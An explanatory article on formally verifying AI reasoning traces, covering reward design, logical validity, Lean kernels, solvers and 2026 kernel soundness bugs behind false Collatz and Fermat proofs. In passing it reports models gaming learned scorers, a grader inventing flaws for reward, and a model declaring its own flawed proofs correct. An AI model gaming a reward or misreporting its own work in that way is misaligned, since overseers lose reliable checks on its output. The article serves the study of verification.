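# Formal verification of AI reasoning traces and the limits of mechanical proof checkers

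## What a reasoning trace is and what checking one can mean

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many current models write out their working before answering a hard question. They restate the problem, try a method, calculate, and sometimes change course. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. To verify a trace formally, researchers translate some or all of it into a formal language, in which every statement has one exact meaning, and run a program that checks each step against fixed rules. The method works best in mathematics and logic, where people already agree on the rules. The significance of a passed check depends on exactly what the program checked.

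### What a trace contains

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) follows a trace in which a model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied the number's five digits by four, because each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, and got 20. It then converted the number to decimal (419,430) and calculated from there that it has 19 binary digits. It noted the conflict, rechecked its arithmetic, and correctly settled on 19 after finding the error in its first attempt. The leading 6 is 110 in binary, and the zero that pads it to four digits does not count at the front of a number.

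Anyone checking this trace has to decide what to check. The figure of 20 is false, but the model later withdraws it, so a checker that required every line to be true would reject working that most teachers would pass. Many lines also make no claim. Bogdan and colleagues sorted the sentences of 20 such traces, all from one mid-sized model working on difficult mathematics questions, into eight kinds. About a third were calculations, a fifth were recalled facts, 15.5% were plans, and 14% expressed doubt or backtracked. A plan can be good or bad, but it is neither true nor false, and no rule of logic applies to it. The traces averaged 144 sentences, and a person or program has to extract an argument from them before checking can start.

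### Why models write traces

The main reason is computational. A model produces each token with one pass through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence, however long the problem is. Writing a token and reading it back gives the model another pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having small models multiply together a long string of elements from a particular group with 60 members. Theory predicts that a fixed number of passes does no better than guessing on this task once the input is long enough. Models that wrote down the running product solved every length up to 128. With filler in place of the written chain, accuracy fell to chance, about one in 60. On two mathematics benchmarks, the accuracy of openly available reasoning models fell by 52 to 82 percentage points when they had to answer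 without their chains.

In an analysis of more than 100 papers, cited in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), written reasoning steps helped mainly on mathematical and symbolic problems. They made little difference or even did harm on questions of common sense and knowledge.

A trace is therefore primarily working memory and only secondarily an explanation, and none of He and colleagues' results require it to be readable or faithful to the model's computation. When they shuffled the sentences of finished traces and asked the models for an answer, accuracy changed by at most 0.045, because a model could still pick out the sentence that stated the result. Shuffling the lines of a proof would break it, since each line depends on earlier ones. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the text of a trace may also be wrong, misrepresent the computation behind it, or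 have no influence on what the model computes next.

### Why training rewards the answer

Developers improve these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, explains that developers score answers because, for many tasks, nobody can easily demonstrate the right steps, but a program can check the result. The simplest score is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

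The Chinese company DeepSeek published an example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It rewarded the paper's first model, R1-Zero, for giving a correct answer and for putting its working between two markers, but placed no constraint on what the model wrote there. During training, the model's score on the AIME, an American school competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) credits the work with wide influence on that year's research.

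Outcome rewards are easy to compute when the answer is known, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they don't show which step caused a failure. They also give full credit to a correct answer reached through bad logic or through errors that happen to cancel, as *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out. The same paper adds that the method has no final answer to compare when the task is to prove a theorem. Training on answers does not reliably improve the reasoning either. In experiments on small models, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) found that traces became a poorer guide to the answer on 17 of 40 tasks.

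One remedy is a process reward, which scores each reasoning step. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) cites several studies in which models trained to score steps improved mathematical reasoning more than models that scored only the result. But human step labels are expensive, and DeepSeek avoided learned scorers for both steps and results in R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because, in large-scale training, a model learns to raise its score without doing better work.

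There is a cheaper way to get step scores, and it changes what they mean. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it: take the trace up to a given step, let a model write a number of continuations, and score the step by the fraction that reach the reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the target as a probability,

r(k) = P(correct final answer | question, steps 1 to k).

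This measures whether the trace is on a promising path, not whether step k follows from anything. Bogdan and colleagues estimated nearly the same quantity for the binary-digits trace, using 100 continuations from each sentence. The estimate jumped at sentence 13, where the model switched to converting the number to decimal. That sentence was the best move in the trace, but it was a change of plan and contained no inference that could be valid or invalid. A false step would also score well if the model nearly always corrected it later.

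Some recent training rewards formal proofs. *VeriLogic* (2026) bases part of the reward on whether a machine accepts a proof that the model submits with its answer, but the checks "do not independently verify every natural-language reasoning step".

### Valid steps and sound arguments

Logic has a standard way to judge whether a step is right, regardless of the final answer it leads to. A premise is a statement that an argument starts from. A step is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. An argument is sound if its steps are valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the same definitions. Here are three arguments for the same conclusion.

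| Premises | Conclusion | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| All dogs are mammals. All mammals have lungs. | All dogs have lungs. | Valid, with true premises, so sound |
| All dogs are birds. All birds have lungs. | All dogs have lungs. | Valid, with a false premise, so unsound |
| All dogs are animals. Some animals have lungs. | All dogs have lungs. | Invalid, with a true conclusion |

The third argument is easy to mistake for valid because its premises and conclusion are all true. Replacing "lungs" with "wings" shows that it is invalid, because the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* calls a case like this a counterexample.

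An outcome reward would give all three arguments full marks. Knowing which statements are true also rarely helps to find the invalid one. As a textbook from the CAUL OER Collective explains, it helps only when the premises are true and the conclusion is false, because no valid argument can have that combination.

Logicians usually hold that validity depends only on form, the pattern of words like "all", "some" and "not", which is why a machine can check it. A program needs no information about dogs to accept the first argument and reject the third. For the same reason, it will accept the second unless someone has supplied the fact that dogs are not birds.

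The grammar of an ordinary sentence doesn't always show its logical form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "Tony is a ferocious tiger", from which it follows that Tony is a tiger, with "Clinton is a lame duck", from which it doesn't follow that Clinton is a duck. Logicians therefore use artificial languages, in which the grammar of a sentence does show its logical form. Ordinary reasoning also leaves premises out. "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" becomes valid by form once we add the definition of a bachelor as a premise. Reasoning traces leave out many such premises. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by splitting each step into three parts before checking it: the premises and earlier conclusions it uses, its unstated background assumptions (that a father is a parent, for instance), and the new conclusion.

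### Checking by rule and checking by judgement

A rule-based checker tests whether fixed rules permit each step in a formal text. If the rules are sound and the program applies them correctly, acceptance means that the conclusion follows from the stated premises, regardless of who wrote the text or how persuasive it sounds. It does not mean that the premises are true or that the formal text matches the trace. A failed check is harder to interpret, because the step may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the problem may be too hard for the program. Because of this last possibility, Hu and colleagues give partial credit to steps that their program can neither confirm nor refute.

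The alternative is judgement: a person or another model reads the trace in ordinary language, without translating it into a formal one, and decides whether it holds up. A good judge can also notice a false premise or a forgotten case, or object that an argument proves something irrelevant. But a judge cannot guarantee that its verdict is right. Shao and colleagues trained a model to grade whole proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarding it for agreement with experts' grades. The grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low grade while inventing the flaws, so they trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the scores came from that second model. They also found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to declare it correct, even where the separate grader easily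 found errors.

With these repairs, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Human experts assessed the proofs. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved also passed all 64 of the system's own gradings. That is good evidence that the proofs are correct, but 64 readings by one model can share a blind spot that more readings will not reveal.

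Work by He and colleagues shows that a model that scores each step in a single pass can check a chain only if each step follows by a short computation from the question and a few earlier steps. If a step hides a long calculation, the model would have to redo it, which it cannot do in one pass. This limit does not apply to graders that write out their own analysis before scoring, such as the one built by Shao and colleagues.

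*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends mechanical checks, such as verifying arithmetic or running a proof checker, wherever they are possible, and would treat grading against a written rubric as weaker evidence. That ranking seems right for judging whether steps follow, but in practice the two kinds of checking are mixed. In LogicTrack, a model translates each step into formal language and a judge decides whether the background assumptions are acceptable, so only the part in between is rule-based.

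### Separate questions

The limits of formal checking now matter in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents running one of its models had produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the run took 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, far more than anyone will read. Translating the proof into Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker, and checking it took another 17 hours. Independent mathematicians were still reviewing the result later that month, partly to confirm that the statement in Lean matched the mathematical claim.

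"Has this reasoning been verified?" is thus several questions in one, and a yes to any of them leaves the rest open:

- Does each step follow from the premises and the steps before it?
- Is the checker reliable, so that it never accepts a step its rules forbid?
- Does the formal statement mean what the people who posed the problem meant (translation fidelity)?
- Is the proof that the machine checked the same proof that the author wrote in ordinary language, or a different route to the same statement?
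- Does the trace match the computation that actually produced the model's answer (faithfulness)?
- Does anyone understand the argument, and why its conclusion holds?

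## Formal proof and how a machine checks it

A rule-based checker works on patterns of symbols, so someone has to specify in advance which patterns count as statements and which statements may follow from which. A formal language is a set of symbols with exact rules for combining them. A program can use those rules to determine that "p → q" (read "if p, then q") is a statement and that "→ p → q" is not.

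An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. An inference rule allows a statement of a certain form to be derived from statements of certain other forms. Modus ponens, for example, allows q to be derived from p and p → q. A derivation is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom, a premise or the result of applying a rule to earlier statements.

The binary-digits trace supplies an example. Let p be "419,430 is at least 2^18 and less than 2^19", and let q be "419,430 has 19 binary digits". Then this is a derivation of q from two premises:

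1. p (premise)
2. p → q (premise)
3. q (modus ponens, from lines 1 and 2)

To check line 3, a program only has to confirm that line 2 consists of line 1, an arrow and line 3. It does no arithmetic and doesn't check whether line 1 is true. Proving line 1 would take a longer derivation from axioms about numbers.

Derivations of serious theorems are far too long to write by hand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives the sizes of two formal proofs. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Both projects used a proof assistant, a program that helps a user build a formal proof and then checks it. Lean is mathematicians' favourite proof assistant, partly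 because its shared library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems that a new proof can cite.

### A three-line proof in Lean

Lean does not store a proof as a numbered list. It borrows an idea from programming, where every value has a type: 7 has the type "natural number", and a function that turns numbers into numbers has the type "number → number". In Lean a proposition is also a type, and its members are its proofs. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the project's tutorial, explains what this does to "if". A proof of p → q is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q, so modus ponens amounts to applying a function to an argument. Here is the derivation again, for any p and q:

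```
theorem detach (p q : Prop)
    (hp : p) (hpq : p → q) : q :=
  hpq hp
```

The name "detach" is arbitrary. The first line introduces two propositions, p and q. The second assumes a proof of p, named hp, and a proof of p → q, named hpq. The statement to prove, q, comes after the last colon on that line. The third line is the proof, an expression (Lean users say "term") that applies hpq to hp.

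The kernel, the small program that makes the final check, computes the type of this term and compares it with the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write a kernel of their own, sets out the procedure. For our term it runs as follows:

1. Look up the type of hpq. It is p → q, a function type, so the kernel goes on. For any other type it would stop with an error.
2. Look up the type of hp. It is p.
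3. Compare this with the input that hpq requires, which is also p.
4. Conclude that the whole term has the function's output type, q.
5. Compare that with the stated theorem, q, and accept.

Suppose an author had a proof of q instead and tried to derive p from it by writing "hpq hq". The kernel would reject the proof at step 3, because the function requires a proof of p and hq is a proof of q. The fallacy of affirming the consequent is therefore caught as a type error, like passing a word to a function that needs a number.

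When the kernel compares two expressions, it unfolds definitions and simplifies both sides, so a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 can consist of the single word "rfl", which means that the two sides simplify to the same thing. The kernel also treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so once it has accepted a theorem, later proofs can use it regardless of how it was proved.

### The elaborator, tactics and "sorry"

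People write Lean in a much looser form than the kernel reads. A parser turns the text into a tree, and a program called the elaborator translates the tree into the kernel's small core language, filling in whatever the author left implicit. Authors rarely write whole terms, and instead use tactics, small programs that build a term by working on the goal. We could replace the last line of our proof with "by apply hpq; exact hp". Here, "apply hpq" reduces the goal q to the goal p, and "exact hp" closes it. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* prints the terms that both styles produce for a nearly identical theorem, and they are the same.

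Users don't have to trust a tactic, because a buggy one produces either a bad proof term, which the kernel rejects, or no term at all. The same applies to a language model that writes Lean proofs, so its tendency to make things up matters little here. However, the kernel can't tell whether the theorem statement is the one intended. If the author or the elaborator produces a different statement, the kernel will check the proof against that statement instead.

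Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for unfinished proofs. It lets someone lay out a long argument as a chain of smaller claims and fill in the proofs later. It uses an axiom called sorryAx, which supplies a member of any type, and so a "proof" of any proposition. Lean displays a warning where "sorry" occurs, but according to Lean's reference manual, the editor still puts check marks beside a finished theorem that relies on an unfinished one. The command "#print axioms", followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem uses directly or through other theorems, so it shows whether the theorem depends on sorryAx.

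| What the list contains | What it means |
|---|---|
| propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound | Lean's three standard axioms, which ordinary mathematics uses freely |
| sorryAx | There is a gap in this proof or in one it relies on |
| An axiom created by the tactic native_decide (in older versions, Lean.trustCompiler) | Compiled code did a calculation, so the proof also depends on Lean's compiler |
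| Anything else | Someone added an assumption |

Lean has three standard axioms. Propext makes equivalent propositions equal. Classical.choice picks a member from any type that has one, and it yields the law that every proposition is either true or false. Quot.sound lets mathematicians treat related objects as one object, as when they identify 13 with 1 on a 12-hour clock. Adding new axioms is riskier because, as Lean's *Axioms* points out, Lean cannot check whether they are consistent.

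For proofs by AI, the current manual recommends more than checking for a clean list. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends a tool named comparator. The reader writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through a kernel, and confirms that it proves that statement. Such precautions are not yet routine. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a long-running blog on Lean, warned that nobody had systematically run the tests that AI-generated code needs.

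### Two designs for a trustworthy checker

The kernel is itself a program, so it may have bugs. Designers of proof assistants have two main ways of dealing with this, which Paulson (2022) compares in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*.

One answer is to keep the complete low-level proof, called the proof object, so that anyone can check it again with a different program. A proof assistant that allows this with a small checker meets de Bruijn's criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. A sceptic can then write a checker and trust only that program and the logic. Lean follows this design and exports proofs to a file. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes writing a new checker as more than an afternoon's work but within reach of a dedicated amateur. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents a checker that can check the whole of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than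 the official kernel. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), there were 36 checkers by December 2026, and Lean users turned to Breitner's own when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared that November.

The other answer came from the computer scientist Robin Milner. In 1972 his proof assistant, Stanford LCF, ran on a machine with about one megabyte of memory, and large proofs filled it. Its successor, Edinburgh LCF, saved memory by discarding each proof step after carrying it out and keeping only the resulting theorem. The system then needed a way to stop users' programs from declaring theorems without proving them. *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (Gordon, 2015) describes Milner's solution. The programming language has a protected type called "theorem", and the only functions that can create a value of this type are the axioms and rules of inference. Users can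 write any tactic they like, and a faulty one may fail or prove something useless, but any theorem it produces has been derived by the rules. Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants descend from this system.

Milner's design leaves no record of a proof to check again, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel that ran. Paulson, who has worked on such systems since the 1980s, defends this trade-off in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), arguing that proof objects take up a lot of memory and reporting knowing of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In July 2026, a false proof that exploited a fault in Lean's kernel got past a second checker as well. But de Moura (2026) replies in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof needed a separate bug in each program, and that the second checker's developers had already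 fixed theirs.

Paulson's other argument seems stronger. Lean's kernel contains built-in rules for defining new data types, and the July fault was in those rules. In Isabelle, users derive the same definitions from a few primitive axioms, outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. That is a good reason to want a smaller kernel, but not a reason to discard proofs. An exported proof lets outsiders check an AI company's theorem on their own machines, and Milner's design keeps no proof to export. Outsiders can still rerun the proof script, but they need the whole system it was written for.

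Both designs ignore the script that a person or model wrote. Paulson would like scripts to be legible too, because a reader who distrusts computers could then follow the argument, and because an unexpected turn in a proof can reveal a wrong definition.

### How a solver checks a step

A solver needs only the premises and the conclusion, whereas Lean also needs someone to supply the proof. Solvers are more convenient, but their range is narrower. Tan (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that more automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express.

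A step is valid if its conclusion q cannot be false when the premises are true or, equivalently, if the premises and "not q" cannot all be true together. To check a step, the user gives the solver the premises and "not q" and asks it to find a way to make them all true. If the solver searches exhaustively and finds none, q follows from the premises.

Let p be "the number ends in 0" and q be "the number is even". To test the step from p and p → q to q, we submit the formulas p, p → q, and not q. Each of the four ways to assign true and false to p and q makes at least one of these formulas false.

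| p | q | A formula that comes out false |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | not q |
| true | false | p → q |
| false | true | p |
| false | false | p |

The solver returns "unsatisfiable", so the step is valid. Real solvers work out which values are forced instead of writing out such tables, which double in length with every added letter. Here p must be true, so p → q forces q to be true, which conflicts with "not q" and ends the search. When no value is forced, the solver guesses one and backtracks if the guess leads to a conflict.

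The reverse step tries to infer p from q and p → q. The solver checks the formulas q, p → q, and not p. It returns "satisfiable" and can supply the assignment that makes them all true, with p false and q true. The number 4 is a counterexample of this kind because it is even but does not end in 0. The result means that the premises either leave p open or rule it out. Here p could still be true, since the number might be 10. A second query, with p in place of "not p", distinguishes the two cases. If that query is unsatisfiable, the premises contradict p.

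A solver can also return "unknown". It may have run out of time, or it may have no complete method for that kind of formula, such as statements about all whole numbers that involve multiplication. The user can't infer from this answer whether the step is valid.

The two definite answers also differ in how easily anyone can confirm them. Anyone can confirm "satisfiable" by putting the assignment into the formulas. "Unsatisfiable" is harder to confirm because it rests on a search that found nothing, and a bug could have cut that search short. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek faced this problem when they used a solver to colour the whole numbers from 1 to n in two colours, so that no three numbers like 3, 4 and 5 (where 3² + 4² = 5²) all have the same colour. This is possible up to n = 7,824, and the colouring itself is the evidence. To show that it is impossible for n = 7,825,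 they had the solver write out a proof that its search was complete, in a format that an independent program could check. This applies de Bruijn's idea to solvers.

### What logic puts out of reach

Checking a derivation is a decidable problem, meaning that a program can always finish and give the right answer, because the derivation has finitely many lines and each line needs only a finite comparison with the rules. Lean is a slight exception, because its kernel also calculates. According to Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, some input can make the kernel run forever, but as far as the developers know, this has happened only with code written to cause it. Such input wastes time but doesn't lead the kernel to accept anything false.

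Finding a derivation is harder than checking one. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can correctly decide, for every statement in the ordinary logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", whether it has a proof. A program can go through all possible derivations in order of length, and will eventually find a proof if one exists. If none exists, the search may go on forever, and the user can never be sure that the next derivation won't be a proof. This is one reason solvers that handle such logic will never be able to eliminate the answer "unknown".

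Checking a reasoning trace falls between checking a complete proof and searching for one, because someone has to fill in the steps and premises that the trace leaves out. Larger gaps require more searching, so a time-out on a trace with large gaps is weak evidence against the trace.

#### Why one contradiction is fatal

Any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose a system proves both p and "not p". From p it can derive "p or q", for any statement q. "Not p" rules out p, so q follows. Lean's derivation is shorter. Lean defines "not p" as p → False, where False is a proposition with no proof. A proof of p and a proof of "not p" therefore give a proof of False, and a built-in rule derives any proposition from that. *Axioms* gives a two-line example that adds False as an axiom and then proves that 2 = 5.

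People who test kernels look for a proof of False, because a kernel that accepts one can be made to accept any statement. Solvers have a similar problem. If a user enters premises that contradict each other, perhaps through a translation error, then the premises and "not q" are unsatisfiable for every q, and every step looks valid. The user can easily guard against this by first checking that the premises alone are satisfiable, at least when the solver can decide that.

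#### What a checker has to assume

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system, meaning one free of contradictions, cannot prove its own consistency if a program can list the system's axioms and the system can express a modest amount of arithmetic. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including that it is consistent.

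Logicians therefore prove consistency relative to some other system. For Lean, that system is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus an axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that ZFC alone cannot prove they exist. If either system is consistent, so is the other. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove the stronger result that both systems prove the same statements in the language of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of them.

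That result concerns Lean's logic, which the program might not implement correctly. In a message in the Lean users' Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Carneiro distinguished the claim that everything the kernel accepts is a theorem of Lean's logic from the claim that the logic has a model in set theory, and so cannot prove False. Carneiro was more worried about the first, since a big program leaves "a lot of room for trivial errors". Gödel's theorem limits what can be proved about the second. Programmers have begun to prove kernels correct, but such a proof has to assume something. For one such kernel, de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, identifies the assumption as the consistency of the set theory used in the proof.

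None of these theorems shows that a particular trace is beyond checking. Church and Turing ruled out a method that works for every statement, but a given statement may still have a short proof that a program finds at once. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind leaves some statements of arithmetic undecided. But if a trace derives its conclusion in the system, that conclusion is not one of those statements, and the checker can confirm the derivation line by line. Trusting the conclusion still requires assuming that the system is consistent, but a mathematician who proves a theorem on paper from the axioms of set theory also assumes that those axioms are consistent.

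## When an accepted proof is not a proof

Lean can appear to approve a false theorem for several reasons, and each needs its own remedy. The kernel may have a bug, so that it accepts a derivation its rules forbid. The kernel may work correctly but rely on a false result from another program, such as the compiler. Or the test may check the wrong thing, such as whether a file compiles without errors, which it can do without proving the theorem. All of these have happened since 2025. A second kernel protects against a bug in the first, but it doesn't help if nobody checks which theorem the file proves.

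### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, or multiply it by three and add one if it is odd. Extensive computer searches had found no exception. Then, on 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, written with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda, the main outside checker for Lean proofs, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in the programming language Rust.

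The disproof was wrong. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False, which showed that the problem had nothing to do with Collatz. A disproof of an open conjecture might be correct, but a proof of False means that either the logic is inconsistent or the program has a bug, and in this case it was a bug. According to de Moura, Lean's chief architect, the developers posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. Breitner reviewed it, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

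The bug concerned data types that refer to themselves. Lean lets users define a tree, for example, as a node with a list of smaller trees. Because "tree" occurs inside "list" here, the kernel first rewrites the definition in a simpler form. In some definitions of this kind, the rewriting dropped an expression that nothing else used, so the kernel never checked that the expression made sense. If it didn't, the kernel could accept a proof of any statement.

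Nanoda did check that position, but it had an unrelated bug in how it handled expressions that extract one part of a larger object. The disproof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the position that Lean's kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and a repaired version was about a week old when Gopinathan reported Lean's. The newest nanoda should therefore have rejected the disproof.

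A single proof that exploits two unrelated bugs is suspicious. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had recently become good enough to find them.

A third checker, Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for such data types is a port of the official code, so its agreement would have added no evidence. Acceptance by several checkers is good evidence only to the extent that their authors wrote them independently.

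An ordinary definition could not have triggered Lean's bug, because the elaborator would have rejected the nonsensical expression. But a Lean file may also contain programs that run while Lean reads it, such as tactics, and these can pass a definition straight to the kernel. Some users proposed restricting these programs. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker has other ways around the elaborator, and because Lean's design requires the kernel to reject bad definitions without relying on the elaborator.

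### What a second kernel catches

The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. On 22 July, three days before Kumar published, the developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This bug could also yield a proof of False, but Lean (2026) treats it as less serious in the release notes. To exploit it, a hostile program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where cruder ways to cheat already existed. It did not affect people who used Comparator, which exports a proof to an inert file before checking it. The Collatz bug survived the export, and Lean (2026) warns in the notes for that bug that it could make Comparator accept an invalid proof too.

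After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, to search the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity, and they found more mistakes. Lean (2026) lists 12 changes to the kernel in the August version, including the repairs from July. Five of them fixed soundness bugs, which could let a false theorem through, and a sixth may have fixed another. Most of the rest were extra precautions. Only two of the soundness bugs, the Collatz bug and one from the later search, could get past Comparator when it ran the official kernel alone.

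These bugs bear on the dispute over whether proofs are worth exporting and rechecking. On 30 July, after the Collatz disproof but before the results of the search, Paulson said he knew of no error that a kernel had missed and an independent checker had caught. He compared proof objects to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere, only for it to break down at the same moment as the first. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes from OpenAI's search.

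Whether this refutes Paulson depends on what he meant by "detected". At least one of the new bugs let a false proof through the official kernel and the export, and nanoda rejected such proofs. But researchers found the bugs by searching the kernel's code for faults, not because nanoda had rejected a theorem that people believed. They also established that nanoda did not share the faults. If Paulson meant detection in ordinary use, his statement still holds.

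Ordinary use is a poor test of a second checker, though. All these bugs required a program that handed the kernel something the elaborator would have refused, and people trying to prove a theorem rarely write such programs. We would therefore expect even a very good second checker to go a long time without raising an alarm. For proofs from an untrusted source, it matters more whether a second kernel would reject a proof built to exploit the first, as nanoda would have done in the August cases.

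Paulson acknowledges that his own system, Isabelle, has had soundness bugs, though few, and recommends the smaller systems HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone who cares mainly about soundness. He adds that some of the soundness bugs in Rocq, another proof assistant with a large kernel, came from similar built-in machinery for recursive functions. The Lean developers partly accept the diagnosis, since they are now simplifying the logic of Lean's kernel to make checkers easier to write.

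Lean's developers have encouraged people to write more kernels. They added tests based on the Collatz bug to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site where anyone can submit a kernel. According to a June 2026 presentation (Lean, 2026), having many kernels is useful because a disagreement between two independent ones about a proof exposes a bug that neither would have revealed alone.

### A contradiction from the compiler

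In September 2026, Marc Ilunga of the security firm Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor displayed its usual check marks beside it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) explains that the error was in a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text, not in the kernel.

Many Lean functions have two versions, a logical definition that the kernel reasons about and a compiled version that runs quickly. The two should always give the same result, but they differed for one function that extracts part of a string. Given an extremely distant position, the logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original string.

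The mismatch matters because a proof can use the result of compiled code, which Lean records as an axiom. Here the kernel could compute that the piece of text was empty, but the axiom recorded it as non-empty. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel checked the proof correctly, but the proof relied on a false axiom.

According to Lean's manual, external checkers cannot check such proofs because they have no access to the compiler, so another kernel could not have checked this one. But there is a warning in the list of axioms, which for Ilunga's theorem contains the three standard axioms and a fourth that marks a compiled calculation.

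Ilunga's team found the mismatch while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report and fixed the mismatch itself after five days. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 were affected.

### Kernels with a proof of correctness

More tests and kernels make an undiscovered bug less likely but can't rule one out. A stronger remedy is to prove that a kernel never accepts a proof of False. Paulson mentions that HOL Light already has a version verified in this way, called Candle. For Lean, Carneiro had been working for years on such a proof for lean4lean, but in August 2026 it did not yet cover the data types involved in the Collatz bug. De Moura expects completing that part would have exposed the bug.

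Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, looked for a faster route while on leave that summer. His first idea was a checker that would justify each of its steps in a second, simpler logic based on set theory. Such a checker needs no general proof of correctness, since each proof it accepts comes with its own justification. On 30 July he described the plan to Anthropic's model Claude, and after some weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib. But building the justifications made it too slow for practical use, and he gave it up.

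The project that succeeded, con-leche, requires this effort only once. It consists of a kernel written in Lean and a proof about that kernel. De Moura writes that Claude produced both under Breitner's close supervision, and describes con-leche as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. The theorem is that any collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, every type stands for a set, and every term of that type stands for a member of the set. False stands for the empty set, which has no members, so no accepted term can be a proof of False.

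This excludes the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz disproof and also addresses the suspicion that Lean's logic is flawed. It does not slow checking. On Mathlib, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in around 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

Some assumptions remain, including that the set theory used for the model is consistent, as the previous section explained, and that the proof about con-leche is correct. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, although con-leche exists to guard against errors in that kernel. The reasoning is not quite circular, because a kernel bug does harm here only if the proof about con-leche happens to exploit it. The known bugs took contrived definitions to trigger, and anyone can also check the proof with nanoda.

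The proof also concerns only con-leche's source code. Lean's compiler turns that code into the program that runs, which uses Lean's runtime library, including its routines for very large numbers. Ilunga's string function shows that the source code and the running program can behave differently. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used the tool Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura argues that a remaining error in con-leche most likely comes from Lean's compiler or runtime, and that Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same error. A proof that both programs accept is therefore well protected against such errors, although the argument also relies on Aeneas to represent Rust correctly.

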